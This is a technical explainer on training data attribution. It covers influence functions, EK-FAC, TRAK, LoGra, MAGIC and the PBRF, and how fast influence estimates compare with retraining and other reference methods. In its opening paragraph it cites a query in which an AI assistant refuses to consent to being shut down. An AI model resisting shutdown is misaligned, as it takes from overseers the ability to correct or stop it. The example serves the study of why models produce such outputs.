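# Checking fast influence estimates: agreement with costlier methods, and resemblance between top-ranked training data and model output

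## What influence scores estimate and how the fast versions save work

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training data for its effect on one chosen output of the model. This output is called the query, and it usually consists of a prompt and the model's response. In one query from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses. A reader can't tell from the words alone whether such a response repeats a passage of fiction from the training data or draws on many texts with a common theme. Scores for individual training examples provide evidence about this. Engineers also use the scores to debug models and choose training data, and Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, hope to use them to credit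 and pay the people whose text was used to train a model.

Many methods used on large language models derive from influence functions, a technique from 1970s robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. An influence score is a method's estimate of a training example's effect on the query. Nobody can compute the textbook version for a model with billions of parameters, so practitioners use scalable estimates that take shortcuts, and they then need to check whether the shortcuts made the scores less accurate. They can compare the scalable estimate with a reference method, which is either a method that needs more computation or actual retraining of the model. With less effort, they can run a resemblance check, in which they read the top-ranked training examples and judge whether they look like the query. What either check can detect depends on what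 the score estimates and what each shortcut leaves out.

### The leave-one-out effect

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, to lower the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a text. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the query's loss after retraining the model without that example. An increase means the example had been making the response more probable, and a decrease means the opposite.

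Measuring leave-one-out effects turns the question "which training examples made the model produce this?" into an experiment, but one that requires retraining the model separately for every training example. It can also miss the effect of examples that matter as a group. If the training data holds two copies of the same news story, removing either copy leaves the other in place, so both may have a leave-one-out effect near zero even if the story is the whole reason for the response. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists missed group effects among the known weaknesses of this target, along with its sensitivity to random variation between training runs.

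### The influence function

Influence functions replace removal by a change of weight. In the ordinary training loss, each of the N examples carries weight 1/N. Give one example an extra weight ε, and the parameters that minimise the loss shift a little; setting ε to −1/N amounts to removing the example. Rather than retrain at that weight, one computes how fast the best parameters move at ε = 0 and extends that rate in a straight line. Calculus supplies the rate, −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss on the training example and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by −1/N gives the shift in parameters that removal would cause. A dot product with q, the gradient of the query's loss, then converts this shift into a change in the query's loss:

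leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The factor 1/N is the same for every training example and does not affect the ranking, so the influence score is usually just

influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The training gradient g has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the parameter rises. The query gradient q has the same form and shows which parameter changes matter for this particular output. The inverse Hessian converts the training gradient into the parameter change that removing the example would cause. With a single parameter at the bottom of a parabola of curvature h, removing an example with gradient g moves the minimum by an amount proportional to g/h, so the same gradient moves the parameter further when the curvature is low. With many parameters, the eigenvectors of the Hessian are the separate directions and its eigenvalues are the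 curvatures along them. A training example with a small gradient can therefore have a large influence if the gradient lies along a low-curvature direction on which the query also depends. Most errors in the shortcuts arise in this division by curvature.

The sign convention for influence scores differs between publications. In the formula above, a positive score marks an example that helped the response. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a review, keeps the minus sign from the derivation, so helpful examples have negative scores. Two implementations need the same convention before their scores can be compared, because a mismatch would make methods that agree perfectly appear to disagree completely.

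The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, that it curves upward in every direction there, and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions, because their loss is flat in many directions and curves downward in some, and developers rarely train them to convergence. Inverting the Hessian means dividing by its eigenvalues, which is impossible if one is zero and gives enormous, unstable scores if one is tiny. The usual fix replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and has no negative eigenvalues. It also adds a small constant λ to every eigenvalue, which is called damping, so the score becomes qᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix.

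Damping keeps the arithmetic stable, but a larger λ also reduces the effect of curvature on the ranking. When λ far exceeds all the eigenvalues, H + λI is close to λI, and the ranking becomes that of the plain dot product qᵀg. Choe and colleagues follow Grosse and colleagues in setting λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in every layer. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work has found that with the standard fixes, the estimate no longer targets the leave-one-out effect, so even an exact computation of the damped formula would not reproduce the results of retraining.

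### Two costs that rule out the exact formula

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up about 128 exabytes at two bytes each. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

We can compute the score without building the matrix. Because the score is a product of three factors, we can compute H⁻¹q once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Koh and Liang computed H⁻¹q with LiSSA, an algorithm that approaches the answer in small steps. But each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often require thousands of steps.

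The second large computation is the gradient of every training example, which a full ranking needs even if the inverse takes no work. Computing all these gradients takes about as much work as one complete pass of training. Choe and colleagues estimate that this often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model, and a naive implementation would repeat the computation for every new query. The shortcuts below differ mainly in which of the two computations they reduce.

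### Dropping the Hessian

The simplest shortcut replaces H with the identity matrix and reduces the score to the gradient dot product, qᵀg, which Pruthi and colleagues popularized in 2020. This removes the need to compute an inverse, but the method still needs every training gradient. It also treats the loss as equally curved in every direction in parameter space, so a gradient component in a direction where the parameters can hardly move counts as much as an equal component where they move freely.

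Gradient length causes another problem, which also affects influence functions proper. The gradient of a text is the sum of the gradients of its tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and a few tokens with very large gradients can dominate the sum. Choe and colleagues found that plain influence functions often ranked examples with unusually large gradients first, whatever the query. They therefore normalised each score by the training example's influence on itself. Sindlinger and colleagues instead scale the gradients to unit length, which makes the score a cosine similarity. Both methods produce more sensible top-ranked examples, but the normalised scores no longer estimate the size of the leave-one-out effect. This makes them harder to compare with retraining, because removing an example with a huge gradient may well have a huge effect.

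### Factorising the Hessian: EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the Hessian but imposes a structure on it so that inverting it takes little compute. It first ignores all interaction between layers, which splits the Hessian into one block per layer.

The next step depends on how a layer's gradient arises. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x, its forward activations, by a weight matrix. During backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients from the output of the network back to its input, the layer receives a second vector y: the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single token, the gradient of the weights is the Kronecker product x ⊗ y, a list of every entry of x multiplied by every entry of y. The layer's curvature block is the average of (x ⊗ y)(x ⊗ y)ᵀ, which equals the average of xxᵀ ⊗ yyᵀ. If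 x and y were statistically independent, this average would split into two smaller ones:

average(xxᵀ ⊗ yyᵀ) ≈ average(xxᵀ) ⊗ average(yyᵀ)

K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC builds on, assumes this independence. The assumption saves a lot of computation because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its curvature block has 16.8 million rows and columns. The two factors have only 4,096 rows and columns each, so a computer can invert them easily.

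The eigenvalue correction removes part of the error that the independence assumption introduces. Under K-FAC, each eigenvalue of the block has to be a product of one eigenvalue from each factor. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures how much the gradients vary along each one and uses these values as the eigenvalues. Damping then adds λ to each eigenvalue. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a layer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a text. Grosse and colleagues fitted the two factors as if tokens were independent but measured the eigenvalues on the full sums, so the correction also accounts for some of the dependence between tokens. They restricted the computation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

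The team used EK-FAC to compute influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The factorisation removes the heavy computation of the inverse Hessian but not that of the training gradients, so the team tried two ways to reduce the remaining work. The first was to score every training text by the words it shares with the query and compute influence only for the 10,000 highest-scoring texts. The scores came from a variant of BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. This filter takes little compute, but it biases a resemblance check, because any vocabulary the top-ranked texts share with the query is partly a result of the filter. The second, query batching, computes each training gradient once and uses it for many queries. To hold that many query gradients in memory, the team multiplied each one by the inverse Hessian and compressed the result to a rank-32 approximation,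 with negligible error in the final scores.

### Random projection: TRAK

EK-FAC has to recompute training gradients for each new batch of queries because they are too big to keep. At 16 bits per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. Projection methods shrink the gradients until they fit on disk. Choose a matrix P with k rows and n columns, where n is the number of parameters and k is far smaller, and replace every gradient g by the short vector Pg. The score becomes

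(Pq)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ)⁻¹ (Pg)

The matrix to invert is now only k by k. One pass over the training data produces all the short vectors, and a later query needs only its own gradient and a search through the stored vectors. TRAK, the best-known method of this family, uses a random P and relies on a linear approximation of the network around its trained parameters. *TRAK* (2023) notes in its conclusion that the method is limited by how well this approximation works.

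Why should a random projection preserve influence at all? The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem by which random projections approximately preserve the distances between a fixed set of points. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object that distances are the wrong thing to preserve. The influence score contains an inverse, and projection changes the matrix that one inverts. They prove that without damping, a projection preserves all scores between gradients in the span of the curvature matrix only if k is at least the rank of that matrix, which in a large model is roughly the number of training examples. With damping the requirement is far milder. The size of k then has to grow with the effective dimension, the sum over all eigenvalues h of

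h / (h + λ)

Each direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its curvature is well above the damping, and almost 0 if it is well below. In experiments on small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples, a k between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension was enough.

These guarantees concern how close the projected score is to the unprojected damped score, which can be misleading. Heavier damping lowers the effective dimension and makes projection look more accurate only because it leaves less curvature to get wrong. Hu and colleagues found in their experiments that the damping with the smallest projection error generally didn't give the scores that best predicted how retrained models behaved. An intermediate value did better.

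Projecting the gradients for a batch of b examples means multiplying them by P, which takes on the order of bnk operations, often more than the backpropagation that produced them. With 8 billion parameters and k around 4,000, storing P would take 128 terabytes. TRAK uses custom graphics-card code to avoid storing P, but Choe and colleagues report that it still ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on cards with 80 GB.

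### LoGra: projecting the activations

LoGra, the method that Choe and colleagues propose, is a projection method that never builds the full gradient. It uses the same fact as EK-FAC, that a linear layer's gradient for one token is x ⊗ y, and gives the projection matrix a matching structure, P = P_in ⊗ P_out. An identity for Kronecker products then does the work:

(P_in ⊗ P_out)(x ⊗ y) = (P_in x) ⊗ (P_out y)

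The left side forms a long gradient and multiplies it by a giant matrix, while the right side shortens the two activation vectors separately and then multiplies the short results together. For a text with many tokens, LoGra sums the right side over the tokens.

Suppose a layer has about √n inputs and √n outputs, and each small matrix projects down to about √k dimensions. Shortening one vector then takes about √k × √n = √(nk) multiplications, so projecting a batch takes O(b√(nk)) operations instead of O(bnk). In the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a projection to 64 dimensions on each side turns 16.8 million gradient entries into 4,096. P_in and P_out together have 524,288 entries, whereas an unstructured P would have about 69 billion. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, the LoGra paper reports about 1 GB of projection matrices instead of the 128 terabytes.

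LoGra attaches a small side branch to each layer, made up of P_in, a bottleneck matrix filled with zeros, and P_out. Because of the zeros, the branch doesn't change the model's output. The gradient of the bottleneck, which any deep-learning framework computes automatically, is exactly the projected gradient. Apart from the bottleneck, the branch has the shape of LoRA, a popular technique for efficient fine-tuning. Projecting from both sides predates LoGra, and *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues.

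LoGra's structured projection needs more dimensions than an unstructured one to keep the error equally small. According to Hu and colleagues, an unstructured projection with error ε needs a size proportional to 1/ε². In a structured projection, each of the two small matrices must meet such a requirement separately, so the total size grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the tolerated error then requires sixteen times as many dimensions instead of four. LoGra can still save work overall because each of its dimensions takes much less computation.

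LoGra fills P_in and P_out either with random numbers or by PCA (principal component analysis) initialisation. The PCA version uses the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors, average(xxᵀ) and average(yyᵀ), so that the projection keeps the directions of highest estimated curvature. Choe and colleagues chose the random version for their large language models because the PCA version had done relatively poorly on GPT-2. They suspected that their K-FAC estimate was poorly suited to transformers.

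A lemma in the same paper supplies the argument for dropping low-curvature directions. Let e₁, e₂, … be the eigenvectors of the Hessian and h₁, h₂, … its eigenvalues. Measure each gradient along each eigenvector in units of the square root of the eigenvalue, so that the query gradient has the component uᵢ√hᵢ along eᵢ and the training gradient has vᵢ√hᵢ. The damped influence score then becomes

influence = Σ [hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)] uᵢ vᵢ, with uᵢ² and vᵢ² averaging about 1

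The weights in brackets sum to the effective dimension. Damping acts as a soft cutoff, since a direction keeps nearly all of its contribution when hᵢ is far above λ, half when hᵢ equals λ, and almost none when hᵢ is far below λ. Projection onto the leading eigenvectors is a hard cutoff, with weights of exactly 1 or 0, ignoring any damping. This argument supports the PCA initialisation more directly than the random one, because a random projection is no more likely to keep high-curvature directions than others.

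The statement about averages rests on two assumptions. First, the Hessian must be close to the average of ggᵀ over the training data, so that the mean squared gradient along eᵢ is hᵢ. Second, query gradients must follow roughly the same distribution as training gradients. Choe and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that the model itself generated the queries.

### A two-dimensional example

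These methods can disagree even on a model with two parameters. Suppose the Hessian is diag(10, 0.1), so the loss is steep along the first parameter and nearly flat along the second. The damping is 0.1 and the query gradient is (1, 0.5). Training example A has the gradient (3, 0) and training example B has the gradient (0, 1).

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
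| Gradient dot product | 3 | 0.5 | A |
| Influence without damping | 0.30 | 5 | B |
| Influence with damping 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.5 | B |
| Damped influence, projected onto the larger eigen-direction | 0.30 | 0 | A |

The dot product ranks A first because A's gradient is three times as long as B's and lies along the parameter where the query gradient is larger. Damped influence divides A's score by 10.1 and B's by only 0.2, which puts B first, because B's gradient acts on a parameter that moves much more freely. Projection onto the steep direction removes B's only component, so A ranks first again. In this example, raising the damping term λ above 1.88 also puts A first, without any projection.

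A random projection does little better here. If P projects both gradients onto a randomly chosen line, B ranks first for only a quarter of all directions. The theory gives reason to expect trouble, because the effective dimension of this Hessian is 10/10.1 + 0.1/0.2, or about 1.5, and a line has only one dimension.

In LoGra's defense, the lemma implies that training examples like B should be rare. In the lemma's units, B's coefficient along the flat direction is 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. Its square is 10, while the average squared coefficient over the training data is about 1. At most one training example in ten can have a squared coefficient that large without pushing the average above 1. If the coefficients followed a bell curve, about one in six hundred would.

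Given the assumptions, this is sound for typical training examples, but attribution is a search for untypical ones. In a million training examples, one in six hundred is still more than 1,600, and these are natural candidates for the top of the list. Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores have a heavy tail, roughly a power law, which gives some reason to doubt that a bell curve describes the extremes. A large network also has a vast number of flat directions, and many small contributions can add up. Hu and colleagues say low-curvature directions are safe to drop if the aim is to reproduce the damped score. But they cite 2025 work by Andrew Wang and others which suggests that those directions may matter a good deal for the real leave-one-out effect. If so, a projected estimate could closely match the damped score while both differ from the effect retraining would show.

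### What LoGra saves, and where the saving comes from

Choe and colleagues measured computing requirements on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with a training set of 1 billion tokens and a single A100 graphics card. EK-FAC was the only other method they could run at that size. Speed here means how many pairs of one training example and one query a method scores per second.

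| | EK-FAC | LoGra, 4 queries per batch | LoGra, 256 queries per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples per batch | 4 | 256 | 256 |
| Pairs scored per second | 12.2 | 1,599.6 | 79,003.9 |
| Graphics-card memory while scoring | 75 GB | 14 GB | 15 GB |
| Disk storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |

The paper's headline speed-up of almost 6,500 times compares the first column of the table with the last. These columns differ in batch size as well as method, since EK-FAC handles four queries at once and LoGra handles 256. With four queries each, LoGra is about 131 times as fast, largely because it reads short stored vectors, while EK-FAC has to run the whole model again to recover its training gradients. The remaining factor of about 49 comes from sharing each stored vector among more queries. EK-FAC can also share work among queries. Grosse and colleagues batch them by compressing the query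 gradients so that hundreds fit in memory. The table doesn't include such a run, so LoGra's speed-up over a well-batched EK-FAC is unknown, but it is probably well below 6,500 times.

The saving is still large in practice. By the paper's estimate, EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an A100 to score 256 queries against the billion tokens. LoGra would take a little under two hours at the rate in the last column, after a one-time pass to compute and store the projected gradients. That pass takes about 59 hours at the fastest reported rate of 4,696 tokens per second. LoGra is therefore nearly 200 times faster for a single batch of queries, and the speedup approaches the headline figure as more batches reuse the stored gradients.

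In exchange, LoGra uses about 39 times as much disk space as EK-FAC. Choe and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a terabyte of storage rents for roughly $0.03 an hour and an A100 for roughly $4. The Bergson library of Quirke and colleagues also keeps gradients on disk. It lets users choose no Hessian, K-FAC or EK-FAC, and combine that choice with one-sided or two-sided projection, with or without normalisation. A score labelled "influence" may therefore come from any of a dozen combinations, and if one combination agrees with a reference method, another may not.

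Storage also limits how much of the training data anyone searches. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.5 terabytes per billion tokens, a complete store would take more than 50 petabytes. The 1-billion-token set is only 1/15,000 the size of the training data, and it comes from a public web corpus that Choe and colleagues only presume overlaps with that data. Grosse and colleagues likewise searched only a fraction of their pretraining data. The top-ranked example in such a study is the highest only among those searched, and an unscored example may match the query more closely or influence it more strongly.

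## Choosing the costlier method to compare against

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compares influence scores with two reference methods in a small neural network that predicts the energy efficiency of buildings. The scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the results of retraining the network from scratch without each example, but 0.97 with the results of a modified training objective that starts from the finished network. Calling a scalable estimate accurate therefore means little without naming the reference method.

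The reference methods below are ordered roughly from most to least compute. They also measure different things, so a method that needs less compute is not simply a noisier version of one that needs more.

### Retraining

Leave-one-out retraining, averaged over random seeds, measures how removing one example would change a new model trained by the same recipe. The averaging is necessary because two training runs on identical data give different models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness, which no method can predict from the data.

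The second part means that single-example retraining requires many runs. Suppose that changing the seed moves the query's loss with a standard deviation ten times as large as the leave-one-out effect. With R runs on the full data and R runs without the example, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/R) times that standard deviation. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 800 runs of each kind. The full-data runs can be reused for every example, but each additional example needs 800 more runs. Close agreement with these averages would be the best evidence that individual scores are right, but this much retraining is infeasible for any large model.

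Retraining on random subsets removes many examples at once, which usually makes the effects easier to distinguish from noise. The researcher then checks, usually with the linear datamodeling score, whether summed influence scores predict the retrained models' outputs. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) chose this method over leave-one-out retraining in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. They used 100 subsets with 5 to 100 training runs each, or 500 to 10,000 runs in all, and reused those runs for every query. A close match shows that the scores predict the effect of changing the dataset. It is weaker evidence about any single example, because errors in individual scores can cancel in a sum.

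### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom propose, removes the randomness in training by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. The final loss on the query then depends only on the weight of each training example, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the example is removed. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the loss with respect to these weights, known as a metagradient, and predicts the effect of removal by assuming that the loss changes linearly with the weights. Classical influence functions get this derivative from a formula for the minimum of the loss, which requires an inverse Hessian and assumes that training converged. MAGIC needs neither because it differentiates through the actual training run.

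The computation starts once the model has finished training:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters and the internal state of the optimizer.
2. Go back one training step, load the state and the batch of examples from that step, and record how much each example in the batch affected the query through it.
3. Convert the gradient into one for the preceding state, and repeat until the start of training.
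4. Add up each example's contributions over all steps.

Saving every intermediate state of a large model would take too much storage, so the algorithm saves a few and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it performs the equivalent of T + T log T steps and stores about log T states. Quirke and colleagues offer a variant in Bergson that recomputes less but stores about √T states.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by dropping a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same seed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. Quirke and colleagues wrote their own implementation and, using 400 retrained models, obtained an average of 0.983 over 50 queries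 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The match weakens as the share of removed data grows towards 20%, because a straight line fits less well further from the full dataset.

For small removals, MAGIC can replace retraining with a fixed seed. Its scores apply to one particular model. To estimate the average effect across models trained with the same training recipe, as averaged retraining does, one would have to repeat MAGIC over several seeds.

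MAGIC's main drawback is that each new query needs its own pass back through training, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one metagradient yields predictions for all possible subsets of the data, because it doesn't depend on which examples one later removes. For a single query on the image classifier, MAGIC was faster than TRAK and EK-FAC, which took 20 to 100 times as long. But a set of 100 retrained models serves any number of queries, so beyond about 20 to 33 queries, MAGIC takes more compute than training those 100 models.

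MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the query's loss. Many standard training recipes fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps before the attributed run were enough to restore smoothness, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether the attribution is valid depends on the training recipe. Anyone who uses MAGIC as a reference should therefore first check it against a few dozen retrained models of their own.

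SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues (2024), is an approximation that takes less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as independent and statistically constant within each, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes. Six saved checkpoints were enough in the original experiments. Like MAGIC, SOURCE can handle training that stopped early or went through several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, it reached a correlation of 0.387, against 0.257 for EK-FAC. That makes it a poor substitute for MAGIC for questions about one fixed run, although it may do better against averages over seeds, which are closer to what it estimates. SOURCE also uses EK-FAC for the curvature of each segment, so agreement between the two methods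 may reflect an error they share.

Both methods need access to the training run. For models such as Llama, whose developers publish only the final parameters, outsiders can apply these methods to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training.

### Training further from the final model

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference method for people who have the training data and the final model but can't repeat the training. They can't measure how much an example contributed during the original training, but they can measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. To do this, they train the model a little longer, once with the example and once without, and compare the query's loss. Comparing the two runs removes the effect of the extra training itself, which would otherwise swamp the effect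 of one example. The paper averages the results over 100 random data orders.

This takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but still a lot. For BERT, a language model that the team had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one run took about 12 minutes. Running 100 data orders for each of 50 left-out examples took about 1,000 hours on a graphics card. Averaging over data orders brought the reference closer to the gradient-based scores in every dataset, and most of the improvement came within the first 10 or 20 orders.

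Wei and colleagues compared the scores by cosine similarity, which depends on the signs and relative sizes of the scores but not on their overall scale. They tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and the film reviews. The gradient dot product usually began with one of the highest similarities, then declined as further training continued. Influence functions computed with an iterative solver held steady or improved, but never reached the dot product's highest similarity. EK-FAC matched or beat LiSSA, one of these solvers, on the image data, the film reviews and one tabular dataset, but did worse on the other three tabular datasets.

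A simple calculation shows why such a pattern can arise. Suppose the loss is a parabola with curvature h along some direction, and the learning rate is η. If a removed example has gradient g along that direction, k steps of gradient descent move the parameter by an amount proportional to

g · [1 − (1 − ηh)ᵏ] / h

After one step this shift equals ηg, as the gradient dot product assumes. After many steps it approaches g/h, as influence functions assume. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no damping, training example A has the larger effect for the first 61 steps and example B has the larger effect after that. The length of further training therefore affects which method looks accurate, so a researcher should choose it before seeing the scores.

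Agreement was much weaker for the image classifier and BERT than for the tabular models. For BERT, nearly all the reference scores were close to zero, and only one or two examples per query had a clear effect. On two tabular datasets, the team also retrained from scratch without each example, and the gradient-based scores were almost uncorrelated with the results. A close match with further training therefore shows how the finished model would respond to a little more training, but doesn't establish which data shaped it during its original training.

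### Five differences between influence functions and retraining

Bae and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence functions fail to predict the results of retraining. They divided the difference between influence functions and retraining into five steps, each changing one thing, and measured how much each step changed the model's outputs on the training data. For each model, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time.

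| Change at each step | Image network with two hidden layers | ResNet-20 image network | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap: start from the trained model instead of the original initialisation | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity gap: penalise distance from the trained parameters | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence gap: hold the model to its own predictions instead of the true labels | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
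| Linearisation error: replace the curved response with a straight line | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver error: compute the inverse Hessian product approximately | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

The sizes can be compared only within a column, because the models have different kinds of output. The warm-start gap arises because a neural network has many good solutions, and the one that training finds depends on where it starts. The proximity gap comes from damping, which is mathematically the same as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because much of the change after retraining without an example then comes from the extra training, not from removing the example.

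Bae and colleagues call these three terms "gaps" because they reflect a change in the quantity being estimated. They call the last two rows "errors", which measure how far the computed result is from its target. For logistic regression, a simple model that satisfies the assumptions of the theory, all five terms were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, the gaps were much larger than the errors. The two errors made up about 5% of the total in the transformer, the largest share among the three models in the table. The transformer was the only language model in the study and had just two layers, so the paper gives little direct evidence about the size of the errors in large language models.

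### The proximal Bregman response function

If the three gaps reflect a different target, one can define that target and compute it directly. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To obtain it for one training example:

1. Record the finished model's predictions on all the training data and use them as the new targets. The finished model now fits its targets perfectly, even if its original training stopped early.
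2. Subtract the example's own loss, with weight 1/N, from the objective, so that further optimisation pushes the model to do worse on that example.
3. Add a penalty on the distance between the new parameters θ and the finished parameters θˢ.
4. Minimise the result, starting from θˢ, and measure the change in the query's loss.

Written out, the objective is

(1/N) Σᵢ D(new prediction on i, old prediction on i) − (1/N) · loss on the example + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

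D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction has moved from the old one. For the usual language-model loss, minimising it amounts to training on the old predicted probabilities instead of the true next words. If we treat the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and the loss as quadratic in those outputs, the solution is exactly the damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and the penalty strength λ is the damping constant. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the quantity their influence scores approximate.

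Each removed example needs its own optimisation, which Bae and colleagues ran for half as many passes through the data as the original training. The results can be reused for any number of queries. Across five image networks, the correlation of influence scores with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch. The rank correlation with the PBRF was sometimes much lower, at 0.52 for one network, which matters to users who look only at the top of the list. Each of these correlations is quite uncertain because it comes from only 20 removed examples.

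One objection to comparing against the PBRF is that users care about what retraining without the data would have done. The PBRF starts from the finished model, so it can miss an example that shaped early training, even if later training would not have reached the same result without it.

A common reply is that the effect of removing a single example is mostly noise, so failing to predict it matters little. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Nguyen and others retrained models from scratch. They found so much variance from initialisation and data order that they recommended reporting a distribution of scores for each example instead of a single number. Bae and colleagues say that the PBRF is good enough for many practical uses. In one test, they gave random labels to 10% of the training images, used the PBRF to compute each image's influence on itself, and inspected the images in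 order of that influence. Checking the first 20% of images uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels.

The reply gives a good reason not to judge a method by one retraining run per example. I don't think it justifies replacing retraining with the PBRF in general, because noise explains only part of the mismatch. MAGIC predicts retraining almost perfectly once the seed is fixed, whereas EK-FAC reached only 0.257 against the same retrained GPT-2 models. Some of that shortfall may come from effects specific to one seed. EK-FAC doesn't try to estimate these, but they are real effects on that model. Finding wrong labels is also easier than explaining a particular output, so success there doesn't show which reference is right for explanation.

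### Solving the damped formula more exactly

A developer who only wants to check whether a shortcut changed the scores can compare them with a more exact solution of the same damped formula. This takes one long computation per query, plus the training gradients. Conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving large systems of equations, improves its answer in steps that each require a product with the Hessian. Wei and colleagues found conjugate gradient too slow for their image classifier and for BERT. They could run LiSSA on both models, but it and a variant took about 500 hours in total on a graphics card.

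LiSSA's answers are not always close to exact. It builds up the inverse as a sum of T terms, and along a direction of curvature h it recovers only the fraction

1 − [1 − (h + λ)/σ]ᵀ

of the correct value, where σ is a scaling constant. With λ = 0.001, σ = 100 and 5,000 terms, all within the range that Bae and colleagues used, a completely flat direction gets about 5% of its proper weight. Stopping early thus acts like additional damping and can hide the very errors that a projection makes in low-curvature directions. To check any solver, multiply its answer by H + λI and see whether the product gives back the query gradient.

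A close match with a well-checked solution shows that factorising or projecting the Hessian had little effect on the scores. All three gaps between influence functions and retraining remain, as does the linearisation error. EK-FAC needs the least compute of the reference methods and is often the only one that developers can run on a model with billions of parameters. A match with it shows only that the faster method reproduces EK-FAC's scores.

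### Matching the reference to the purpose

| Purpose | What the user wants to know | Suitable reference | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting contributors | What a typical model trained by this recipe would lose without their data | Retraining without each contributor's whole collection, averaged over seeds | Retraining on random subsets |
| Debugging one's own training run | Which examples caused this output in this run | MAGIC, checked against some retraining with the same seed | SOURCE |
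| Selecting training data | How a different dataset would change the next model's average performance | Retraining on random subsets, removing about as much data as one plans to drop | MAGIC, averaged over a few seeds |
| Explaining one fixed model without access to its training run | How the finished model would respond to a change in the data | Further training, averaged over 10 to 20 data orders | PBRF |
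| Testing a computational shortcut | Whether the shortcut changed the damped scores | A well-checked iterative solution with the same damping | EK-FAC |

The compute MAGIC needs per query matters less for data selection than for explanation, because the average loss on a benchmark counts as one query. Crediting contributors calls for removing training data in groups, because removing items one at a time can miss their joint effects.

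A faster method can agree closely with EK-FAC and still predict the results of retraining poorly, because EK-FAC's own predictions contain errors. In the GPT-2 test by Quirke and colleagues, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between EK-FAC's predictions and the retrained models' losses averaged 0.295. If a faster method's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with EK-FAC's over the same removals, their correlation with the retrained models' losses could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.68. A method that predicted those losses perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.295 with EK-FAC, so a developer who used EK-FAC as the reference would reject it.

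## Measuring agreement by retraining on random subsets

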